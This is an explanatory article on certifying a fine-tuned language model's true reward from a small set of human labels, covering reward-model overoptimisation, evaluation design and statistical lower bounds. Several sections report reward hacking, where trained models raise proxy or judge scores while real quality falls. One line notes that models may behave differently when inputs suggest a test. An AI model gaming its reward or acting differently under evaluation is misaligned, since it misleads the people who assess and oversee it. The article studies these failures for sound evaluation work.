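# Certifying a fine-tuned language model's true reward from a small number of human labels

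## What is certified and why the training reward cannot certify it

A pretrained language model predicts how a text continues. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further, which is called fine-tuning. For many tasks they use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, each answer gets a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rewarded answers more likely. In Go, the rules determine the reward, but open-ended answers have no such rules, so developers have to build the reward from human data (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*).

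The usual way to build it goes back to work such as that of Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, who trained models at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts. People read two summaries of the same post and picked the better one. The team then trained a second network, the reward model, to predict those picks. For a post $x$ with a preferred summary $y_1$ and a rejected summary $y_0$, the reward model $r$ learns by minimising

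$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0)\big),$$

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Finally the team trained the summariser to earn a high $r$, less a penalty for drifting from the model it started as. During that last stage no person reads anything. The reward model does all the scoring, which is what makes the method affordable. The recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) goes a step further and takes an existing open reward model off the shelf to generate every reward.

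Suppose a software company fine-tunes a customer-support assistant in this way. The model it began with is the *reference model*, and the frozen model that comes out at the end is the *fine-tuned model* (the technical literature says "policy"). The score that training maximised is the *proxy reward*. Before release, the company takes a set of customers' questions, lets the fine-tuned model answer them, and asks raters to mark each answer 1 if it is acceptable and 0 if it is not, following written instructions. Each mark is a *gold label*, and for the purposes of the calculation it counts as correct. The *true reward* is the average gold label the company would get if raters could mark everything:

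$$\mu = \mathbb{E}\,[G(x,y)],$$

where $x$ is a question from the stated set, $y$ is the fine-tuned model's own answer to it, $G$ is the gold label, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over both. With labels of 0 and 1, μ is simply the share of acceptable answers. The company can pay for 400 labels. It can also have another language model mark tens of thousands of answers for very little money, and any automated scorer that stands in for a rater in this way is a *judge*.

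### Why a rising proxy reward is weak evidence

The formula for training the reward model uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing. A proxy reward of 2.3 therefore doesn't correspond to any particular share of acceptable answers, and a release threshold based on the proxy reward would be arbitrary.

A rise in the score looks more informative. But put the proxy on the same scale as the labels and write it as gold label plus error. Then

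change in average proxy = change in true reward + change in average error.

The training log contains only the left-hand side, and training raises whichever term on the right is easier to raise. A constant error is harmless, because a proxy that equals the gold label plus a constant still ranks all answers correctly. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses this case to show that a badly calibrated proxy need not mislead. Errors are dangerous when they vary with something the model can change, such as length or tone.

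How bad this gets depends on the kind of error. Take the mildest case, random noise $Z$ that has nothing to do with the gold score $X$. The *mean* is the ordinary average, and the *variance* is the average squared distance from the mean, a measure of spread. If both quantities follow a bell curve, an answer whose proxy score is one point higher has an expected gold score that is higher by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

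points. With equal variances, half of any gain in proxy score is real. That is disappointing, but the true reward still goes up. For it to go down, the relation between proxy and gold has to change as training proceeds, and there is a good reason to expect that it will. The reward model learned from comparisons between answers of an ordinary kind, and the fine-tuned model gradually stops producing answers of that kind. Perhaps longer answers were usually better in the comparisons. The reward model picks up "longer is better", and the assistant keeps adding paragraphs well past the point where they help anyone. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyses overoptimisation as exactly this kind of drift, with the reward model's output still climbing while quality as people judge it stalls or drops.

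### The overoptimisation experiments

Stiennon and colleagues had already seen this with human raters. They optimised summarisers to varying degrees against an early version of their reward model and asked labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, and at the heaviest levels the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with the labelers' preferences.

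Mapping the whole curve would have taken a great many human labels, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. The team used most of these pairs to train smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then tracked the large model's "gold" score as they optimised against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which means drawing $n$ answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score.

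The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from where they started, and set the starting gold score to 0. For best-of-n the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

and for reinforcement learning $R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, with α and β fitted to each proxy. The first curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. By $d = \alpha/\beta$ the whole gain has gone, and beyond that the optimised model is worse than the one it came from. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n$ = 1,000 and then checked it up to $n$ = 60,000, so the fit was a real prediction. Larger proxies declined more slowly. A penalty on KL divergence, the standard safeguard, raised the proxy score attainable at a given distance but brought no measurable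 improvement in gold score at that distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

All of this describes how well one reward model stands in for another. The main experiment used no human ratings, and the authors note that the synthetic setting might not carry over, because reward models' errors may be correlated.

The same pattern appears with current methods. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using a language model to check each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, they had both this training judge and a stronger one grade answers to a separate benchmark. The two scores rose together for about 240 steps. Then the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. Their "gold" is again a model,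 and they say that it "is not ground truth". They still take the divergence seriously, because a fixed bias in a judge would shift its whole curve up or down without changing its shape. But they concede that a judge's errors could change as the model changes, which could alter the curve's shape, and that the two curves alone cannot rule this out.

That doubt mostly disappears when questions have checkable answers. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model's proxy reward rose during training while its accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points. After training, it got 141 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and got only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers also became longer and used more legal phrasing and citations.

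*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* recounts earlier theoretical work in which the true reward can rise throughout optimisation, fall from the start, or dip and recover, depending on how the proxy's errors relate to the behaviour that optimisation favours. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, sensibly concludes that divergence between proxy and target is a possibility to measure in each case. For the support assistant, that means collecting gold labels on the fine-tuned model's own answers.

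### What a certificate is

Suppose the raters accept 320 of the 400 answers, or 80%. This is an estimate of μ, and a different 400 questions would have given a slightly different estimate. If the 400 are a *random sample*, meaning that chance alone decided which questions and answers went to the raters, we can predict how much the estimate typically varies. The *standard error* is the typical distance between the sample average and the true average. For independent labels, it equals the square root of the variance divided by the number of labels, here $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/400} = 0.02$, or two percentage points.

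An estimate alone comes with no limit on how often it misleads. *Depth or Description?* (2026), for example, compared methods for deciding what information to gather next, using simulations in which the true answer was known. In four of the comparisons, plain estimates from a held-out sample pointed to the wrong method.

A *certificate* is a statement of the form "the true reward is at least $L$", where a fixed procedure computes $L$ from the data and satisfies

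$$\Pr(L \le \mu) \ge 1 - \delta$$

whatever μ happens to be. In this formula μ is a fixed unknown number and $L$ is the thing that varies from sample to sample. The number δ is the tolerated error rate. Choosing it is a decision about consequences, so it belongs to whoever answers for a wrong release: the company, or a customer or regulator who will rely on the claim. They have to choose before looking at the labels. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, treat such a cut-off as part of the study's design, unchanged in light of the data. A procedure that always reports $L = 0$ meets the definition perfectly, so validity is only half of what anyone wants. The other half is an $L$ close to μ.

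Most people misread the 95% confidence that comes with δ = 0.05. The 95% describes the procedure. If the company certified many models this way, with valid samples each time, at least 95% of the bounds would lie at or below the true reward in the long run. Once computed, a particular bound, say 0.767, is either right or wrong, and Greenland and colleagues list "a 95% chance of containing the true value" among the common fallacies about published intervals. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how trained people interpret such results. In one of them, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a confidence interval. Only about 2% rejected all six, and experience made almost no difference.

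This matters when a certificate decides whether a model is released. Suppose the company ships any model with $L \ge 0.75$. Shipping a model whose true reward is 0.72 would be a *false positive*. This can happen only if $L$ exceeds μ, so the *false-positive rate*, the share of substandard models that pass, is at most 5%. The share of *shipped* models that are substandard can be much higher. Suppose 90 of 100 candidates are substandard. Up to 4.5 of them pass on average. If 8 of the 10 good models also pass, more than a third of the shipped models are substandard, even though every certificate came from a valid procedure.

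The bound is usually one-sided because the company would not hold back a release over the chance that the assistant is better than it looks. Greenland and colleagues recommend a one-sided test in the parallel case of a new drug that has to be at least as good as the standard one. A one-sided bound is also slightly tighter. Using the bell-curve approximation, a two-sided 95% interval for the support assistant runs from 0.761 to 0.839, and half of the permitted error covers the chance that the upper limit is too low. Assigning all of the error to the lower side raises the lower bound to 0.80 − 1.645 × 0.02 = 0.767. An upper bound is used instead when the more serious mistake is underestimating a failure rate. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), on medical question answering, computes an upper bound on the error rate among the answers a model is allowed to give, with δ = 0.05 overall.

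### Judge average, gold average and intended value

The company has, or would like to have, three different numbers. The first is the judge's average score. The judge marked 20,000 of the assistant's answers and passed 91% of them. The second is μ, the average gold label, estimated at around 80% from the raters' 400 marks. The third is the *intended value*, the share of answers that solve the customer's problem, which is what the company wanted in the first place. This may be lower than μ, perhaps only 70%, because some answers that read well will not work and a rater cannot run the suggested fix on the customer's machine.

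Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found both kinds of gap in models trained on medical questions with lists of criteria as the reward. With a weak training judge, judge error grew during training, as a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the judge's newly credited criteria early on and 65% later. With a much better judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The panel also compared the model trained under this better judge with the original model. Using the criteria, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but when asked about quality without the criteria, it preferred the original on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the weight in the criteria went to things an answer should contain, and very little to things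 it should avoid. Every assessor in these comparisons was a model, so the study doesn't show what people would have wanted, but it does show how accurate scoring against an incomplete standard can reward worse work.

Statistical methods can correct for the gap between judge and raters because both have marked some of the same answers. If the judge's marks average 11 points higher than the raters' on a random sample, the company can subtract 11 points from the judge's average over the 20,000 answers and work out how uncertain that correction is.

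The labels provide no correction to subtract for the gap between the raters' judgments and the intended value. Two companies could have raters who give identical marks to identical answers, even though every accepted answer solves the customer's problem at one company and an eighth of them fail at the other. Any procedure that uses only those marks gives both companies the same $L$, and a larger sample of the same labels would not separate them. Telling them apart takes a different kind of observation, such as checking whether the answers solved the problem. Gao and colleagues name the mismatch between labels and human intent as the main limitation of their experiment. Stiennon and colleagues had encountered it in an earlier project, where labelers gave high ratings to summaries that researchers thought were fairly poor. In response, they trained their labelers closely and checked agreement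 throughout. Their labelers ended up agreeing with researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

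## Stating the claim and drawing the sample

The support assistant's true reward is an average, which is undefined until someone specifies which questions, answers and marks go into it. The company should do this in writing before it buys any labels, a practice known as preregistration. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), joint guidance from nine countries and the European Union, says preregistration includes approving a draft of the results report before evaluators start working with the model.

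Suppose the company tries five wordings of the rating question, each on a fresh set of labels, and the assistant is exactly at the pass threshold on all five. Each attempt has a 5% chance of a false pass, so the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.95^5$, or 23%. If the company publishes only the wording that passed, its real error rate is 23%, whatever δ is written on the certificate.

### What goes into the plan

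| Decision | The company's entry |
|---|---|
| Prompt population | Questions that customers type into the support chat in June |
| Model version | The frozen weights of 28 May, with the system prompt (standing instructions) that customers will get |
| Sampling settings | Same randomness setting and server software as in live use; one answer per question |
| Rating question and scale | "Is this answer acceptable?", 1 or 0, under written instructions |
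| Pass threshold | Ship if $L \ge 0.75$ |
| δ | 0.05 |
| Stopping rule | 400 labels, with the bound computed once, at the end |

The population is the entry that people most often leave vague. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US standards institute, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed questions of a test from its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. The interval for the second has to be wider because it accounts for chance in which questions made it into the test, as well as chance in the model's answers. The company needs this wider interval because it cares about customers it hasn't met yet.

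"One answer per question" follows from the same split. Let $B$ be the variance between questions, because some are harder than others, and $W$ the variance between repeated answers to one question. With $m$ questions and $k$ labelled answers to each, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{B}{m} + \frac{W}{mk}.$$

For a fixed number of labels $mk$, the second term is constant and the first grows with $k$, so $k = 1$ is best. If $B = 0.10$ and $W = 0.06$, then 400 questions with one answer each give a standard error of 0.02, and 100 questions with four answers each give 0.034. Treating those last 400 labels as independent would give 0.02, which is too low. How much precision is lost by repeating questions depends on the questions. NIST describes two sets of reasoning problems on which models averaged about 83%. On one, a set of puzzles about tables, the models were more consistent on each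 question but their scores varied more between questions, so repeated answers would have added less precision there than on the other set.

The model version includes the serving configuration as well as the weights. The International Network's guidance warns that different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for instance because one stores the weights at lower precision. It also notes that answers can vary even with the randomness setting at zero, because of how servers group requests. If a company certifies one configuration and ships another, the certificate doesn't cover the model people use.

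Checking the bound after every 50 labels and stopping at the first good result raises the error rate above δ, unless the method accounts for repeated checks.

### Four claims to choose from

The simplest claim is an absolute acceptance rate, such as "raters would accept at least 75% of the assistant's answers." A customer can understand it without knowing about earlier models. But the rate depends on how strict the raters' instructions are, and the claim doesn't show whether fine-tuning helped, since an assistant at 80% may have been at 85% before fine-tuning.

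Claiming that the failure rate is below a tolerance α is the same as claiming that the acceptable rate is above 1 − α, if "failure" only means "not acceptable". Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) set this up as a test in *Noisy but Valid*. They assume that the failure rate is at least α, and certify the model only if the data contradict this strongly enough. A model whose failure rate is at or above α then passes with at most a chosen probability, which corresponds to δ here. With α = 0.25, this amounts to the company's rule. A bound is more informative than the test because it also shows the margin by which the model passes.

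The failure form is most useful when the failure is rare and serious, such as advice that wipes a customer's files. Suppose the tolerance is 1%. A model that fails exactly 1% of the time gives 400 answers without a failure with probability $0.99^{400}$, about 1.8%, so 400 answers with no failures are enough for a certificate at δ = 0.05. The same model has at most one failure about 9% of the time, so even one failure rules out the certificate, and the company should know this before it starts.

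To measure a win rate, raters pick the better of the fine-tuned model's and the reference model's answers to each question. A win rate can show small improvements that a pass mark misses, but it ignores how much each win matters. For example, out of 100 questions, raters might prefer the fine-tuned model's tone on 60 where both answers are acceptable. They prefer the reference model on the other 40, including 10 where only the reference model's answer is acceptable. The fine-tuned model then has a 60% win rate, although its acceptance rate is 10 points lower than the reference model's.

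The paired difference avoids that problem. Both models answer the same questions, raters mark each answer separately, and the company averages the fine-tuned model's mark minus the reference model's. A claim about this average addresses overoptimisation most directly, because a negative average means that training made the assistant worse by the raters' standard. Pairing also requires fewer labels. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, prefers paired comparisons because noise from the question itself cancels out.

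Suppose the company uses its 400 labels on 200 questions, with both models answering each one. Raters accept 160 of the fine-tuned model's answers (80%) and 148 of the reference model's (74%). On 22 questions they accept only the fine-tuned model's answer, and on 10 only the reference model's. The difference is 6 points with a standard error of 2.8, so the one-sided lower bound is +1.4 points. If the two models had answered different sets of 200 questions, the standard error would have been 4.2 points and the lower bound −0.9, so the same marks would no longer show an improvement. Pairing leaves only 200 labels for the absolute claim, which lowers its bound from 0.767 to 0.753.

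The absolute rate is probably the right main claim for a release decision, with the paired difference added if anyone needs to know whether the fine-tuning was worth doing.

### Why the score needs a floor and a ceiling

Each of the four claims is about an average of numbers with known limits, which are 0 and 1, or −1 and 1 for the paired difference. A guarantee that holds for any model depends on those limits. Suppose scores had no lower limit, and one answer in 1,000 scored −1,000 while every other answer scored 1. The true average would be slightly below zero, but a sample of 400 would miss the terrible answers 67% of the time, and the company would then see only scores of 1. Any procedure that turns those scores into a bound near 1 would be wrong far more often than δ allows. If scores couldn't go below 0, the same rare answers could lower the average by only 0.001.

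Raw reward-model scores don't meet this requirement because they have no fixed limits. Mapping them into the range from 0 to 1 gives them limits, but the certificate still applies to the proxy rather than the true reward.

Elo ratings, which come from chess and appear on many model leaderboards, fail for another reason. An Elo rating isn't a score for an answer. It is a number fitted to a whole table of wins and losses, and only differences between ratings have a meaning. A lead of $D$ points predicts a win rate of

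$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}},$$

so a lead of 100 points predicts 64% at any level of quality. Adding a weak model to the table can shift everyone's rating with no change in any answer. The company can certify the win rate against one named opponent instead.

A five-point scale qualifies once the company rescales it to run from 0 to 1. The average can be hard to interpret, though, because 0.75 may mean that every answer got a 4, or that three quarters got a 5 and the rest got a 1. The share of answers rated 4 or higher is usually clearer.

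### Drawing the sample

Feng and colleagues assume that each labelled question-answer pair is drawn independently from one fixed distribution. The simplest bounds also require this, and the protocol is designed to ensure it.

The questions must not have been used in training or in tuning, which includes adjusting the system prompt by hand until the answers look good. In its guidance, the International Network calls breaking this separation one of the most common and consequential mistakes in its area. It suggests 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation as a starting point, but adds that absolute numbers matter more than percentages. For a company with plenty of questions and few labels, the percentages don't matter. The easiest safeguard is to draw questions from the weeks after all training and tuning ended. If a customer in June asks something that another customer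 asked in March, the question stays in, because customers will keep asking it after release.

The frozen model then writes a fresh answer to each question, and the company keeps every answer, including the bad ones. Labels on answers from before fine-tuning describe a different model, so reusing them requires extra assumptions. A random number generator picks the 400 answers to be rated, and nobody should replace any of them with answers that look more interesting.

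Raters shouldn't know which model wrote an answer or which result the company hopes for. Blinding will often be partial, because removing model names doesn't hide style, and a fine-tuned model may write noticeably longer answers. If raters score answers one at a time, mixing in some from the reference model at least stops them from assuming that every answer comes from the fine-tuned model.

When raters compare two answers, the order should be random. Arawjo lists response position among the known biases of language-model judges, and randomizing the order for human raters takes no extra effort. Take two equally good models, and suppose that in 10% of comparisons the rater picks whichever answer comes first. If the fine-tuned model always comes first, its expected win rate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 55%. With 400 comparisons, the typical lower bound is 50.9%, which is above 50% and would certify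 an improvement that does not exist. Random order brings the expected win rate back to 50%.

Finally, the plan needs a rule for missing marks. Suppose raters accept 320 answers, reject 60 and skip 20. Dropping the skipped answers gives 84%, but raters may well have skipped them because they were confusing. Counting them as 0 gives 80%. Because 0 is the lowest possible score, a bound based on that figure is safe whatever the missing marks would have been. Replacing a skipped question with a new one has the same effect as dropping it. The rating instructions should also include a rule for scoring the assistant's refusals, since refusing is sometimes the right answer.

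### How a bad sample produces a confident wrong bound

Suppose the assistant's true reward is 0.72, below the threshold. Routine questions make up 80% of what customers ask, and raters accept 80% of the answers to them. The other 20% are hard questions, and raters accept 40% of those answers. The bell-curve approximation gives these typical results for 400 labels:

| How the company got its 400 questions | Share accepted | Standard error | Typical $L$ |
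|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of real questions | 72% | 0.022 | 0.683 |
| 100 were in the training data, and the model now answers all of those acceptably | 79% | 0.020 | 0.756 |
| Staff discarded the hard questions as "unclear" | 80% | 0.020 | 0.767 |
| Staff wrote the questions themselves, and only 5% are hard | 78% | 0.021 | 0.746 |

The last three bounds are all above the true reward, and two of them are high enough that the company would release the assistant. The standard errors don't reveal the problem and even shrink a little, because the formula measures only the random variation in drawing from whatever the company sampled. With the hard questions excluded, the bound exceeds 0.72 about 99% of the time, instead of the promised 5%. Buying 4,000 labels instead of 400 makes the problem worse, raising the typical bound to 0.790.

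If the company knows the real shares, it can correct the last case by weighting its routine and hard questions 80 to 20, but it can't reweight questions it threw away. Leakage is difficult to spot afterwards, so some evaluators prevent it by keeping the questions secret. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the programme that NIST announced in July 2026 uses test data that developers can't see. Real questions are also less likely than invented ones to look like a test, and the International Network's guidance notes that models may behave differently when something in the input suggests one.

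### What official guidance asks for

Arawjo cites two government bodies as asking for better statistics, NIST for confidence intervals and the Canadian AI Safety Institute for measures against judge error. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* opened a draft of voluntary practices for comment until 31 March 2026. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends both measures against judge error and confidence intervals, the latter for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has a 95% interval from 74% to 89%.

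Its explanations of that interval can mislead. It describes the interval as the range of scores to expect if someone repeated the evaluation with similar questions, but a repeat would land inside the first interval only about 83% of the time, because the repeat has sampling error too. It also says that if two models score 83 and 87, their overlapping intervals may leave no statistical reason to prefer either. Arawjo objects to reading overlapping error bars by eye, and the paired example above supports the objection. The separate 95% intervals there, 74% to 86% and 68% to 80%, overlap, yet the paired comparison shows an improvement.

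The Canadian institute recommends that people spot-check a judge's outputs, and says that this can catch and correct systematic mistakes. Spot checks can catch them, but if staff correct 50 of the judge's 20,000 marks, the average moves by at most a quarter of a point, and the judge in the running example is 11 points too generous. The International Network's guidance is more useful here. It recommends validating the judge against human judgements on a representative sample, and lists prediction-powered inference as an option. The guidance's formal scope is narrower than the company's problem, because it covers automated evaluations with existing tests but not how to interpret the results, as the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) points out.

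Reporting that the judge mostly agrees with people isn't enough either. Arawjo shows that a real judge had what researchers call "substantial agreement" with human raters, yet tests on its raw scores still produced a convincing but false finding. A reader of the company's certificate would need to see how many answers both the judge and the raters scored, how the company chose those answers, and how far the judge's average score was from the raters' average.

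## Bounds from human labels alone

After the raters mark the sample, the company needs a formula to compute $L$ from the marks. Different formulas can give values of $L$ that differ by five percentage points on the same marks, which is enough to decide whether the company releases the model. Suppose the company could pay for only 200 labels, and raters accepted 180 of the answers. As in the plan, δ is 0.05, each answer belongs to a different randomly drawn question, and the company fixed both the model and the number of labels beforehand.

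### Hoeffding's bound

The best-known general bound is Wassily Hoeffding's, from 1963. It assumes only that the labels are independent and lie between 0 and 1. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, give it in the form a certificate needs. With $\bar X$ for the average of the $n$ labels,

$$L = \bar X - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The proof is short, and its last step comes back later in a better bound. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, lay it out as follows. Hoeffding showed that for any label $X$ between 0 and 1 with average μ, and any positive number λ, the quantity

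$$\exp\big(\lambda(X-\mu) - \lambda^2/8\big)$$

has an average of at most 1. Multiply these quantities together for all $n$ labels. Because the labels are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages, so it is also at most 1. Now, a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 can reach 1/δ no more than a fraction δ of the time, since otherwise those cases alone would pull the average above 1. (This is Markov's inequality.) So the product stays below 1/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. Taking logarithms and dividing by $n\lambda$ gives

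$$\bar X - \mu < \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n\lambda} + \frac{\lambda}{8}.$$

Any λ works if it is chosen without looking at the labels. The right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda = \sqrt{8\ln(1/\delta)/n}$, where it equals the square root in Hoeffding's formula.

The margin depends only on $n$ and δ, so the company can work out how many labels it needs before buying any. At δ = 0.05, a margin of 0.10 takes 150 labels, a margin of 0.05 takes 600, and a margin of 0.02 takes about 3,750. Halving the margin quadruples the number of labels needed, while lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.01 takes only 54% more labels for the same margin.

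With 200 labels the margin is 0.087, so $L$ is 0.813, well below the 90% that raters accepted. Most of the gap arises because Hoeffding's formula ignores the labels' variance. A pass/fail label with acceptance rate $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, which is largest at $p$ = 0.5. The term λ²/8 covers that worst case, so an assistant at 90% (variance 0.09) gets the same margin as one at 50% (variance 0.25).

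### The exact binomial bound

For pass/fail labels there is no need to be so cautious. If the true reward is $p$, the number of accepted answers out of $n$ follows the binomial distribution, and anyone can compute the probability of every possible count. Clopper and Pearson used this in 1934. Their method tries each candidate value of $p$, asks how often it would produce at least as many acceptances as the raters gave, and discards the candidate if the answer is less than δ. The bound is the value at the edge:

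$$\sum_{k=X}^{n} \binom{n}{k} L^k (1-L)^{n-k} = \delta,$$

where $X$ is now the number of accepted answers. If the assistant's true reward were 0.85, raters would accept 180 or more out of 200 less than 3% of the time, so 0.85 is out. At 0.87 it would happen about 12% of the time, so 0.87 stays in. The edge is at 0.858.

The guarantee holds for every μ and every $n$. The method discards the true value only when the count lands in a set of high results that has probability at most δ under that true value. Statistical software computes $L$ directly, as a quantile of what is called a beta distribution. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, also derives an approximation that works well from about 40 labels. Adapted to a one-sided lower bound, with $\hat p = X/n$ and $z$ = 1.645, it reads

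$$L \approx \hat p - z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}} - \frac{(2\hat p-1)z^2 + 1 + \hat p}{3n}.$$

Everything before the final fraction is the bell-curve bound, usually called the normal approximation. In the example, this bound is 0.865, and the final fraction lowers it by 0.007.

| Accepted | Hoeffding | Exact binomial | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 of 200 | 0.813 | 0.858 | 0.865 |
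| 320 of 400 | 0.739 | 0.764 | 0.767 |
| 200 of 200 | 0.913 | 0.985 | 1.000 |

The middle row is the company's original sample. With a pass threshold of 0.75, the company would ship the model if it used the exact bound and hold it back if it used Hoeffding's, even though both bounds are valid. At 90% acceptance, it would need about 850 labels instead of 200 to get a bound of 0.858 from Hoeffding's formula. On pass/fail labels, the exact bound is never lower than Hoeffding's, so Hoeffding's is useful there only for quick planning.

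### When the normal approximation is too optimistic

The normal approximation is nearly harmless for a sample like the company's, as the first two rows suggest. But it estimates the standard error from the same sample as the average. When acceptance is high, a sample that happens to have a high average also has a small estimated standard error, and both raise the lower bound. In the last row, the estimated standard error is zero, so the approximation certifies the assistant as perfect without justification.

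With 200 labels and a true reward of 0.865, raters accept at least 180 answers nearly 9% of the time, and whenever they do, the normal bound is above the true reward. At a true reward of 0.866 the error rate drops to about 6%, because the bound is then wrong only if raters accept at least 181 answers. At 0.985 it is almost 20%, four times the certificate's nominal rate. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) showed that this erratic behaviour is much more persistent than people had assumed, and that the usual textbook rules for when the approximation is safe can't be trusted.

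The bootstrap, a popular alternative, has the same problem. It draws new samples from the observed labels and measures how much their averages vary. If all 200 labels are acceptances, every resample contains only acceptances, and the interval again has zero width.

### What simulations on small evaluation sets found

How much this matters in practice has become a point of disagreement. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends normal standard errors for language model evaluations in general, and regards the bootstrap as unnecessary in simple cases. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this is fine with thousands of questions but not with fewer than a few hundred. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the bell curve for large samples.)

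Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 evaluations for each, with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. They then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy (its coverage). With 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the normal approximation had 92.5% coverage, and coverage was lower with fewer questions.

Arawjo ran a similar test in 2026 with twelve pass rates between 2% and 98%, which puts more weight on the extremes. Normal intervals contained the true pass rate 69% of the time with 15 items and 91% with 100. In the worst combination of pass rate and sample size, coverage was 17%. Coverage can fall this low because a model with a 98% pass rate gets ten out of ten 82% of the time, and the interval then shrinks to the single point 100%, which misses the true rate. On samples from real benchmark results, coverage was higher,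 at 85% with 15 items and 95% with 100, probably because fewer of those results were close to 0% or 100%.

These figures are for two-sided intervals, but a certificate is one-sided. *Evaluating alternative one sided coverage intervals for a proportion* (2009) points out that one-sided bounds are harder to get right because the distribution of the sample proportion is skewed. In a two-sided interval, too few misses on one side can partly offset too many on the other. For an assistant with a high acceptance rate, the excess misses are cases where $L$ is too high, which is the error δ is supposed to control.

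Both simulation studies favor the Wilson interval over Clopper and Pearson's exact interval. Wilson's method also uses a bell curve, but it tests each candidate $p$ with the standard error that $p$ implies, so the interval doesn't shrink to a single point when every answer passes. In Arawjo's simulations, the Wilson interval contained the true $p$ 95.3% of the time on average and 90.8% in the worst case, while the exact interval averaged 97.6% and never fell below 95.0%. Bowyer and colleagues call the exact interval overly conservative, and *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021) questions whether an interval for a proportion should aim for guaranteed coverage.

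That is a sensible position if the aim is to report many results with error bars that are right on average. But a certificate must keep its error rate below δ *whatever μ is*. Wilson's one-sided bound for 200 acceptances out of 200 is 0.987, and an assistant whose true reward is just below that has all 200 responses accepted almost 7% of the time. The exact bound avoids this and is only slightly lower. In the main example it is 0.858, compared with 0.860 for Wilson's. Thulin finds that the exact two-sided interval is longer than Wilson's by about $1/n$ on average, or half a percentage point with 200 labels, and notes that some regulators require exact intervals. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026), a language model study, uses the exact method because the coverage of normal-style intervals is too low near 0 and 1.

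The earlier paired comparison can also be tested exactly. The two models' marks differed on 32 questions, and 22 of those differences favoured the fine-tuned model. If fine-tuning had made no difference to the acceptance rate, each difference would be equally likely to favour either model, and the probability of 22 or more favouring the fine-tuned model would be 2.5%. This is below δ, so the conclusion that fine-tuning helped doesn't depend on the bell curve approximation. The test shows only that the improvement is above zero, and gives no lower bound on its size.

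### Graded scores

Suppose the raters had used a five-point scale, and "acceptable" meant a 4 or a 5. Of the same 200 answers, 20 got a 5, 160 got a 4 and 20 got a 3. Rescaled to 0–1, the average score is 0.75. The binomial distribution no longer applies, because a label can take more than two values. Hoeffding's bound still applies and gives a lower bound of 0.663, but this is looser than necessary because the scores vary little. Their standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 0.11, while Hoeffding's bound allows for one as large as 0.5.

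If the company knew the variance, it could use a smaller margin. It doesn't, and plugging in the sample variance as if it were the true one would repeat the mistake of the normal approximation. Maurer and Pontil's *empirical Bernstein bound* uses the sample variance $V$ and adds a term to cover the chance that $V$ is too small:

$$L = \bar X - \sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

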